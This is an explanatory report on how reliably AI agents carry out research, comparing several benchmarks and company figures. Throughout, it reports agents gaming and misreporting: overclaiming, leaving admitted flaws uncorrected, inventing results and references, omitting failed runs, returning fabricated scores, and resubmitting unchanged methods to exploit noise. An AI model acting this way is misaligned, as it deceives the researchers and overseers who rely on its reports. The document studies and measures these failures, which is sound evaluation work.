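An agent can make this mistake even when it has a score. In the AutoResearchEval run on recovering the hidden parameters of equations, a positive score meant that the agent beat the reference solution. The agent's average over six problems ended at −1.96, mainly because one problem stayed at −12.1.

| Problem | Fourth attempt | Fifth attempt | Contribution to the final average |
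|---|---|---|---|
| Waves (KdV equation) | +0.93 | +0.93 | +0.16 |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.08 |
| Reaction–diffusion, first parameter | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.08 |
| Reaction–diffusion, second parameter | +0.38 | +0.79 | +0.13 |
| Turbulent flow | −2.38 | −2.38 | −0.40 |
| Flow through porous material (Darcy) | −12.1 | −12.1 | −2.02 |
| Average | −2.03 | −1.96 | |

The final average is

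(0.93 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.79 − 2.38 − 12.1) / 6 = −11.76 / 6 = −1.96

After the fourth attempt, the agent correctly identified the Darcy problem as the main cause of its low average. When one more try failed, it concluded that the data did not allow a better answer and turned to the second reaction–diffusion problem. It gained 0.41 there, which raised the average by only 0.41 / 6, or about 0.07, and the sixth and seventh attempts changed nothing.

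The agent could have gained the same 0.07 by raising the Darcy score from −12.1 to about −11.7. Halving the Darcy deficit would have added about 1.0. Earlier work on this problem had raised its score from −56.5 to −12.1 over the first four attempts, so one failed attempt was weak evidence that no further progress was possible.

Even if the agent was right about the Darcy data, it chose the wrong problem to work on next. Raising the turbulent-flow score from −2.38 to zero would have added 0.40 to the average, about six times what the agent gained. That score never changed in seven attempts. Fei and colleagues noticed that the agent had logged five wins when it had only four, wrongly including turbulent flow. Because of this mistake, the agent probably overlooked its second-largest problem.

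It would have helped the agent to list the six scores before each attempt and estimate how much the average would rise if it worked on each problem. This would be harder in the shadow evaluations, because nobody could say in advance how much an untested research idea was worth.

### What five runs can establish

The shadow evaluations cover two research questions and five runs: two pilots without extended reasoning, the two main runs and one repeat with a different model. The graders scored only the two papers from the main runs. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both times in 25% of such pairs. The two scores are therefore good evidence that the agents are unreliable at this work, but they don't show that success is rare.

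The graders knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably affected the scores less than one might expect, because the referee subagent raised many of the same objections after seeing only the paper. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which was enough to get them rejected without review.

The researchers' expectations are another possible source of bias. The core team is known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. Seven of the twelve surveyed coauthors had also predicted that poor creativity and judgement would be the main cause of any failure, and the team later found something close to this in the logs. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent over a hundred hours reading those logs. It published the reviews and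 survey responses so that others could check its reading, and it would like to include researchers who disagree with it in future studies.

A weak harness could also have caused the failures. Before the runs, eleven of the twelve coauthors thought a better harness would or might fix the agents' shortcomings. The researchers therefore repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This setup restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped with budget left.

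Opus had stopped exploring too soon, but Sol explored for too long. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went on trying one hypothesis after another, and when Sol began larger tests of a promising candidate, it had too little left to do them properly. Both agents ended up with experiments that were too small, and neither made a new contribution. Sol did better than Opus in finding and using a dataset with a real change in conditions.

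The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. But the researchers had refined the OpenClaw setup several times and put less work into the Codex setup, so neither run shows the best a harness could achieve.

The original teams also had months and used far more GPU time. More time would probably not have saved the agents' papers, since neither Opus agent used all the time it had. The graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number.

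### Creativity, judgement or fixation

The study's coauthors disagree about why the agents failed to change direction. Some blame a lack of creativity, because the agents found no new approach after their first ideas failed. Others blame poor judgement or reasoning, or think the agents became fixated on an early view of the problem.

A general shortage of ideas seems the least likely of these explanations, because both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and interesting. The agents may still have lacked a narrower kind of creativity, such as the ability to redesign a failed experiment or reframe the question. The paper favours this explanation.

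Poor judgement explains more of the agents' behaviour than fixation does, including the weak data, the hasty rejections and the failure to separate fatal criticisms from minor ones. Fixation best explains why the agents rarely used a fresh subagent to start again. It could also explain why keeping better records doesn't necessarily help. The study cites an experiment in which three leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve.

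Restarting the TabPFN run from its fourteenth hour with three new agents could help to separate these explanations. The first would receive only the original question, the second would also receive the full record of the six failures, and the third would receive an expert's list of new approaches, some promising and some poor. If the first agent found good new approaches and the second did not, fixation would be the likely cause. If neither found any but the third chose well from the list, the agents probably lacked ideas. If the third chose badly or dropped a promising approach after one small test, poor judgement would be the better explanation.

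## Checking and reporting their own findings

Most people read an agent's report and never open its files, so the agent has to check its own work first. This involves three separate tasks: finding flaws, acting on them, and making the report match the files. Suppose an agent reports that its new learning-rate schedule beats the usual one. If it notices that it trained the baseline for fewer steps, it has to rerun the baseline or withdraw the claim. It also has to compare each number and each step described in the report with the logs and the code.

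Agents often find serious flaws, especially when they run code, but they are much worse at acting on what they find. They also often claim more in their reports than their experiments support.

### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

AutoResearchEval has the most evidence on this because its judging agent compared the reports from 800 runs with the files behind them. Fei and colleagues define the main failures as follows.

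| Failure | What the label requires | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flaw | The agent identifies a severe flaw in its review but doesn't fix it before delivery | 82.5% |
| Overclaiming | The agent exaggerates its findings and hides negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
| Unsupported conclusion | The agent's claims don't follow from what its experiments produced | 77.5% |
| Departure from the method | The code does something fundamentally different from the method the agent described | 72.1% |
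| Missed flaw | The agent's final check misses a fatal error in the logic or code | 62.8% |
| Untraceable claim | Nothing in the code or logs produced what the agent claims | 60.5% |
| Invented results | The agent makes up measurements, tables or charts during analysis | 15.6% |

Leaving flaws uncorrected is the most common of the 45 patterns. In one run, an agent using Opus 4.8 simulated how strongly a molecular system preferred one of two mirror-image forms. It reported a clear preference of 2.0 kcal/mol, compared with exactly zero in a control. In its review, the agent pointed out that the control could only give zero, because the simulation had tried the same set of positions for both forms. It also noted that individual energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol, but it kept its original conclusion.

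When agents criticise their own work, the criticism is nearly always valid. The judge recorded a mistaken or invented criticism in only three of the 800 runs, all of which Fei and colleagues consider borderline.

But agents also miss many flaws. An agent using MiniMax-M3 miscalculated statistical power as 23%, where the standard method gives roughly 8% to 14%, and its review praised this calculation as the paper's strongest contribution. In 660 runs, the judge recorded a flaw that the agent admitted but did not correct, and in 502 it recorded one that the agent missed. At least 362 runs had both, so an agent that admits to one serious problem may well have overlooked another.

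### A broken baseline in a forecasting study

In another run, an agent had to test whether a small, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a deep network. It downloaded real energy data and compared two generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input, with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It trained each model on an earlier period and tested it on a later one. The smaller GAM's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

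The LSTM, however, had hardly learned anything. The agent measured its fit with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. The LSTM scored 0.076, although the agent noted that a score above 0.6 is typical. Beating this LSTM was therefore very weak evidence that the GAM worked well.

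The GAM may not have been very good either. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the GAM's own R² was about

1 − 0.776² × (1 − 0.076) ≈ 0.44

This is also well below 0.6, so a properly trained LSTM would probably have beaten it.

The agent wrote in its review that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". But the abstract still opened with the 22.4% advantage, so anyone who read only the abstract would have believed a claim the agent had rejected.

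The agent could have retrained the LSTM, added a naive forecast or rewritten the abstract, but it did none of these. Retraining might first have required diagnosing why the training had failed. The naive forecast, which repeats the last observed load, takes one line of code, and the agent had asked for it in its own review. It would have shown whether the GAM had learned anything useful, but not whether the GAM could beat a working deep network. Rewriting the abstract was the simplest correction and required no computing.

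The 22.4% figure was correct, so an audit that only compared the report's numbers with the files would have found nothing wrong.

### How far the 82.5% depends on the instructions

The instructions probably made uncorrected flaws more common. In the open-ended tasks, the agent had to write its report, reread it as a sceptical referee and append a review naming the weakest point. It also had to hedge its one-sentence conclusion if the evidence was weak, but no instruction explicitly required it to revise the report after the review. An agent that followed the instructions literally could describe a flaw in its review and leave the abstract unchanged.

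The judge's instructions probably raised the rate further. It normally had to list at least three problems with each agent's self-review, and only four of the six patterns for that stage occurred more than a few times. It also had to count it as a failure when an agent named a flaw without correcting it.

The problem also occurs outside the appended reviews. In 60.8% of runs, the agent acknowledged an anomaly or contrary evidence during its analysis, without needing a final review to find it, and then ignored it in the conclusion. The same judge produced this figure, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

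Fei and colleagues attribute these failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents don't consistently check their results, revise them and question their approach. This describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain it. An agent might leave a flaw in place because it treats the review as a separate piece of writing, is short of time or underestimates the flaw's importance. Repeating the runs with an explicit instruction to revise the report and an hour reserved for revision could help separate these explanations.

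### Reports that don't match the files

An agent can misreport its work by changing a number or by drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct one. An agent using GPT-5 mini removed half the weights from a small neural network and reported that the network's energy use had fallen to about 596 picojoules. The results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the change. The agent had halved the figure because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing weights.

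An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro reported correct numbers but drew too strong a conclusion from them. It trained two object detectors and measured their mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. The standard detector scored 0.015, and a version that split images into frequency bands scored 0.150. The agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement and called it strong evidence for the new design. But neither detector worked, since a usable one would score well above 0.5. The new design also had 1.5 times as many parameters, which could explain some of the gain.

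An agent can also mislead readers by leaving something out, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it omitted its repeated runs in InnovationEval.

Invented results are less common, and some cases are hard to classify. In a meta-analysis of growth studies, an agent using MiniMax-M3 couldn't read one paper's tables because they were images. It assumed a typical weight for the control group, used it to estimate the missing averages, and calculated effect sizes with confidence intervals. It called this step a reconstruction, which was partly honest, but the precise intervals were based on numbers nobody had measured.

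Fabrication rates vary widely between models, while rates of overclaiming and unsupported conclusions vary much less. Each of the eight agents completed 100 runs, so the counts below are also percentages.

| Failure | Fewest runs | Most runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 3 (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5) | 36 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Invented citations or experimental steps in the report | 14 (Opus 4.8) | 66 (GPT-5 mini) |
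| Departure from the method | 54 (GPT-5 mini) | 87 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Uncorrected flaw | 60 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 92 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Overclaiming | 69 (GPT-5 mini) | 88 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Unsupported conclusion | 72 (GLM-5.2) | 81 (three models) |

With 100 runs per agent, the differences in how often agents drew unsupported conclusions are no larger than chance would produce. Opus 4.8 rarely invented results but overclaimed in 86 of its 100 runs, more than any other model except Gemini, so a low rate of invention doesn't mean that an agent's conclusions are sound.

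Some of the low counts are also less impressive than they look. Gemini had the fewest uncorrected flaws, but the count includes only flaws an agent found itself, so superficial reviews can lower it. The judge called Gemini's reviews superficial in 54 runs, more than any agent except GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini departed from its described method least often, but it also gave up early in 44 runs, the most of any agent, so it may have written less code that could depart from the description.

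A harness can check the report against the code. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), an automated research system, a coding agent compares the repository with the manuscript, and a writing agent uses its findings to correct the method section. The corrected section can accurately describe what the program did, but if the program never tested the original idea, that experiment is still missing.

### Agents that check by running code

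Agents can quickly find flaws in each other's work when they open the code. The best evidence comes from the 936-agent study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 35 human laboratories ran the agents for twelve weeks. The agents posted their papers, code and data to a shared server and reviewed each other's work. Most of their experiments trained or probed language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the study is closer to ordinary machine-learning research than most of AutoResearchEval.

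The agents in one laboratory founded a journal. When its referees stopped working during a credit outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each of them:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

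Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

This agent acted on the flaw it found, and others did too. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in total. These numbers aren't comparable with the 82.5% from AutoResearchEval, because it is unclear how many of the other 42 agents had found anything to correct. The agents may have been more willing to correct themselves because others could read their files, and because the community came to give negative results as much credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

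Agents also recalculated headline findings from the saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents copied those numbers correctly, but it doesn't show that the experiments were sound. The inflated accuracy of 91.7% would have passed the same check, because the leaked answers were part of the experiment. An agent has to read how the code produces the number to catch that fault.

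The journal's ordinary referees read only the text and did much worse. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees cannot tell whether a draft has disclosed a weakness or hidden it.

Testing the referees' criticisms with code made them much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the submitted data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms (49%) and 24 of 120 tests of minor ones (20%). The referees had some sense of which problems were serious, but their major and minor labels didn't reliably predict whether the conclusion would fail.

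The agents were less reliable at interpreting results. Of the 552 abstracts with null results, 68% overstated them as proof of no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Similarly, in AutoResearchEval, an agent's classifier gave the same answer for every input and scored exactly at chance. The agent presented this as a discovery about biology, although the obvious explanation was a broken program.

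The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions, close to AutoResearchEval's 78.1%. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because the projects used different standards and the journal's text-only referees often objected to papers that had already fixed the problem.

The agents' papers also scored higher than human preprints for matching claims to evidence, but the raters were two Gemini models that read only the text. The overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

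Outsiders need a system's files to repeat these checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, reports that 83% of the systems have public code but only 38% have public seeds and run records. With the code alone, a reader might find a leaked answer but couldn't check whether the reported score came from the run the agent described.

### Reviews with and without the files

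For ResearchArena, described in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write papers on 13 computer-science topics, with three attempts per topic, for a total of 117 papers. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results with only brief guidelines. The researchers then compared reviews of the manuscript alone with reviews that also used the files.

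An automatic reviewer from Stanford scored the manuscripts on a scale from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results, so they couldn't accidentally repair the evidence they were judging. Finally, two of the study's authors inspected each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
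| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judging manuscripts alone, the automatic reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45. That fell between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. This is weak evidence that Claude Code's papers were as good as the human ones, because the reviewer barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. It scored the two groups 0.25 points apart, while human referees had scored them 1.52 points apart.

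The reviewers gave every agent lower scores when they had access to the files, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Claude Code's manuscripts had looked better partly because the manuscript-only reviewer couldn't see that almost a third of them didn't match their files. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

When judged on manuscripts alone, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher on topics that needed a GPU, but when the files were included, they scored slightly higher on topics that needed only a CPU. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write polished papers in popular fields such as computer vision, but that the experiments in those fields are harder to run correctly.

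The two kinds of review differed in more than access to the files. The reviewers were different, and those with the files also had detailed guidelines that divided the assessment into nine parts. Each agent also reviewed its own papers. The same reviewer would have to score each paper twice, once with the files and once without, to isolate their effect. The mismatches are stronger evidence than the change in scores, because people checked them against the results and configuration files.

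Codex had a low mismatch rate, but 41% of its papers had too little evidence, for example because they used a single small dataset or one seed. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often called its work a pilot study. These limited claims made its reports more accurate without making the research more useful.

### Why the shadow evaluations found so little misreporting

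The shadow evaluations found no significant misreporting in the agents' papers, which seems to contradict these results, but chance could explain the absence of invented results. The two main runs used Opus 4.8, which invented results in 3% of its AutoResearchEval runs. At that rate, there is a 94% chance that two papers would both be free of invented results. Even at the 31% mismatch rate that Zhang and colleagues found for the older Opus 4.6, there is a 48% chance that both papers would match their files.

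Chance can't explain the difference in overclaiming. At Opus 4.8's rate of 86%, two papers would both avoid it only 2% of the time.

The projects measured different things, however. An agent misreports if it gives a false account of what it did or found. It overclaims, or draws an unsupported conclusion, if it describes the experiment correctly but infers too much from it. The TabPFN agent overclaimed when it generalised from a few failed signals. Its grader objected, and AutoResearchEval's judge would probably have recorded an unsupported conclusion. Both projects could therefore find the same fault in a paper, even if only one counted it as a reporting failure.

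The agents in AutoResearchEval also had more reason to report experiments they had planned but not completed. They had about four hours and often lacked suitable data, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had six days and could train real models. ResearchArena's results partly support this explanation, since Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time on its papers and had the most mismatches. But Kimi Code was also a different model from the others, so the short runs may not have caused the mismatches.

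The shadow evaluations also had more checks during the run. Subagents misreported results, but the main agents caught this before it reached the final papers.

The two projects also read the runs differently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers analysed the logs with help from AI and could conclude that a paper had no serious reporting problem. AutoResearchEval's judge could rarely reach that conclusion, because it normally had to list at least three problems with the writing of every report. But it also compared the report with the files in every run, and may have caught small discrepancies that a human reader would miss. Running the same judge on the shadow evaluations, without a minimum number of problems, would show how much of the disagreement comes from how each project read its runs.

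## What stronger models, search procedures and human direction change

A research group with unreliable agents can wait for a better model, organise the agents' search differently, or have people step in more often. Better models and search mainly help with work that the agent can test or score. People are still needed most to decide what to work on and whether to trust a result, and these decisions take the longest to check.

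### Search on real research code

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) tested how much a search procedure helps on code from 48 published machine-learning tasks. For each task, the agent received the paper, its code, the dataset and the published score, and had to beat that score using one H100 GPU. The code was messy, but people had already checked that each training program would start.

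Each model ran in two harnesses. The first, Modular, is a standard agent loop. The second, ARG, is named after the group that built it and, like AIRA-dojo, searches a tree of solutions and can return to an earlier branch. It can also use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising candidates at each stage. With a beam of two, an agent that had tried four changes to a forecasting model would develop the best two and drop the others. ARG also analyses failed attempts and suggests fixes, and it selects which earlier information the model sees.

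The table shows the share of runs that beat the published score and the share that the project's checks flagged for grader-fitting.

| Model and harness | Success, four 6-hour runs per task | Flagged | Success, two 12-hour runs per task | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 10.9% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 33.3% | 22.9% | 47.9% |
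| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 0% | 19.8% | 0% |

In the six-hour runs, ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate while using slightly fewer tokens (10.3 million per run, compared with 11.2 million) and less time, so the gain came from how GPT-5 used its effort rather than from more of it. Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less. Its ARG runs were allowed 12 hours but stopped after 0.8 hours on average, which left little time for the search to help.

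The 49.0% is a rate per run, and GPT-5 had only two long runs per task, compared with four short ones. It succeeded at least once on 27 tasks (56.2%) with the long runs and 30 (62.5%) with the short ones, so a researcher who can identify the best attempt from its score might prefer four short runs. But the agents rarely used their full time. GPT-5 averaged 3.4 hours per long run and 2.4 per short run, or about 6.8 hours per task with the long runs and 9.6 with the short ones. It may have solved three more tasks with the short runs partly because it worked for longer in total.

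Some of the successes may also be luck, because any improvement on the published score counted, however small. The average gains came mostly from a few tasks, with the five largest gains making up between 58% and 98% of the total improvement in each of the eight combinations of model, harness and time limit.

The scoring script runs an evaluation function that the agent supplies, so an agent can cheat by returning an invented number. To catch this, Moukpe and colleagues search the code for hard-coded scores, look for saved models and realistic training logs, and have a language model examine the record of the run. None of the 576 ARG runs failed these checks. This doesn't establish that tree search prevents cheating, because Moukpe and colleagues didn't test ARG's components separately or measure how often their checks are wrong. A missing model file also counts as a serious violation, so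 some of the Modular runs may have been flagged because the agent was careless, not because it cheated.

The benchmark gives one score for the whole job, so it doesn't show which subtasks improved. ARG probably helped most with repairing failed attempts and returning to earlier versions, since it was designed for both and the agent could request scores along the way. The tasks don't test whether an agent can choose a research question or recognise a misleading measure.

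### A stronger model and many attempts

Stronger models have also improved most on tasks with a clear test. GPT-6 Astra repaired far more of OpenAI's research bugs than GPT-5.5 did, while the models in AutoResearchEval overclaimed at nearly the same rates.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers that combine a strong model with many scored attempts. Each one is a Claude Opus 4.8 agent that tries to invent a training method to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a small language model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) or obeying disguised harmful requests.

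Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. After a shared literature review, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and code.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

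closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.60 and the trained one 0.80, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of 27%. If the last figure were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

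The agents reduced all ten of the failures they worked on. For each failure, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains on these hidden benchmarks carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The reductions could be partial, however. In two sycophancy runs with the full harness, the agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

The agents' success also depended on how people had set up the problem. People had chosen several benchmarks that tested the same behaviour in different ways, which made it harder for agents to raise the score without improving the behaviour. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

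The agents closed 23.3% of the sycophancy gap with the shared forum and 17.1% without it, which suggests that sharing results helped, although each figure comes from a single run. This doesn't show that five agents are better than one with the same total computing budget. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that a single agent did at least as well as a team in most tests with equal compute, but those tests covered reasoning about text, not running experiments. The futurist Ramez Naam similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed and that their benefits diminish quickly on harder problems.

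Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could help train a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten behaviours in the study, so it doesn't mean Sonnet 5 replaced most of Anthropic's alignment training.

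### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers then implemented each idea and trained it with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

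The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 methods, each proposed by an agent that could see how earlier ones had scored. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general ability, which is less surprising given that nobody had tried those ideas before. Chen and colleagues also say that this isn't a direct comparison.

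The agents' approach is still attractive because of its cost. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model use, while eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour cost $1,200. The agents also needed GPU time, but for a similar labour cost they produced many tested methods instead of one untested proposal. A fairer test would let the researchers run the same number of experiments, or compare their proposals with the agents' first attempts.

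Starting from a human idea made little difference either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 from ideas the agents chose, and both groups reached similar scores. When an agent has a good metric and trials take few resources, it can quickly replace a poor first idea, so it gains little from being given a better one. The shadow evaluations had no such metric, so a better choice of idea or dataset might have helped much more there.

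The agents also used a narrow range of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two more runs, the harness accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel, and the agents' scores were at least as good as before. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, agents restricted to novel ideas made no progress. People had already heavily optimised the speedrun recipe, so it probably had fewer easy gains left.

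Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random noise. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the rate includes only the cheating that their monitor caught.

### How much direction agents need in practice

Benchmarks usually give the agent a clear goal and then let it work without help. Records from AI companies show how much help agents need when researchers use them for everyday work, although the companies produce these figures themselves.

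OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A one-line correction and a complete change of plan both count as interventions, so the figure doesn't show how much work the people did.

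In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervise the work Claude leads, and fully autonomous work is a separate category. The estimate measures Claude's share of the work, so it doesn't show how often Claude's results were right.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | Who judges |
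|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 4–8 hour tasks | Successful tasks with at least one human intervention | Over half | An AI classifier |
| OpenAI, tasks under 15 minutes | All tasks that succeeded without intervention | 86%, as Naam reads OpenAI's chart | The same classifier |
| Anthropic, work led by Claude | Share of research and development | 26% | Anthropic's own models |

The 86% comes from Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which uses OpenAI's data to argue that real research is much harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents had an 80% chance of completing unaided a task that would take a person about 15 minutes. METR's corresponding estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, on METR's own software tasks, was three hours.

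The gap between 15 minutes and three hours probably exaggerates the agents' weakness. A researcher watching an agent may step in before it can correct itself, and the task then doesn't count as an unaided success. Everyday requests are also often vague, while METR's tasks are well specified. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks aren't equivalent but thinks that doesn't explain such a large gap.

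The data are also biased in the other direction, because OpenAI left out tasks when its classifier couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. Success is often harder to judge when an agent's interpretation of an experiment is doubtful than when its program crashes, so the data probably contain the least evidence about the subtasks that agents find hardest.

OpenAI reports that several teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them, which suggests that researchers have handed some debugging over to agents. High-level planning still accounts for a minimal share of what the agents write. People set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

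An outside review of Anthropic by METR also found that research at the company advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. METR examined internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but said the true speedup could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check these estimates properly.

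In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Agents can therefore speed up a company's research a lot while people still make the main decisions.

### The cost of checking delegated work

Delegation saves a researcher time only if explaining and checking the work takes less time than doing it. Suppose a job would take a researcher H hours. It takes b hours to brief an agent and c hours to check its work, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and the researcher then does the job personally, the expected time is

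b + c + (1 − p)H

Delegation saves time when b + c is less than pH.

For example, a researcher wants an agent to repair a data pipeline, which would take the researcher four hours by hand. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, and briefing it and running a test take 15 minutes each. If the researcher does the repair whenever the agent fails, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7 hours, less than half the time needed without the agent.

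Suppose the agent has to judge whether a failed experiment rules out an idea. The researcher would also need four hours to do this alone, but checking the agent's answer takes three and a half, because the researcher has to read the code, examine the data and consider other explanations. With the same 70% success rate, the expected time rises to 4.95 hours. With an agent that was right 90% of the time, it would still be 4.15 hours, and a perfect agent would save only 15 minutes if the researcher kept checking. A stronger model therefore saves little time on this kind of work until people trust it enough to check less.

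Some work already has cheap checks, but each check covers only certain faults.

| Work to delegate | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a project | Run everything from one script on a clean machine | Code that runs but computes the wrong thing |
| Repairing a reported bug | Rerun the failing test and read the change | A fix that alters the experiment |
| Reimplementing a known method | Compare its outputs with a trusted version | A fault that both versions share |
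| Tuning a model | Score the best version on new seeds with a locked script | A score that measures the wrong thing |
| Copying results into a report | Recalculate the numbers from saved outputs | A badly designed experiment |

Some of these checks need a lot of computing but little human attention. Rerunning a tuned model with 16 seeds may occupy a GPU for days, while the researcher spends a few minutes starting the jobs and reading the average.

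Even quick checks take a lot of time in total when agents produce a lot of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck there. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining step limits the benefit of speeding up the others. If writing code takes 80% of an engineer's time and review takes 20%, writing eight times faster makes the whole job only 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/8), or 3.3 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only five times faster.

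Checking an agent's work can take as much effort as doing it when the agent implements a new method, decides whether an experiment answers the question or chooses what to study next. A new method has no trusted implementation to compare against, so someone has to read the code closely. A researcher checking an agent's decision to abandon an idea may have to run the better experiment that the agent should have run.

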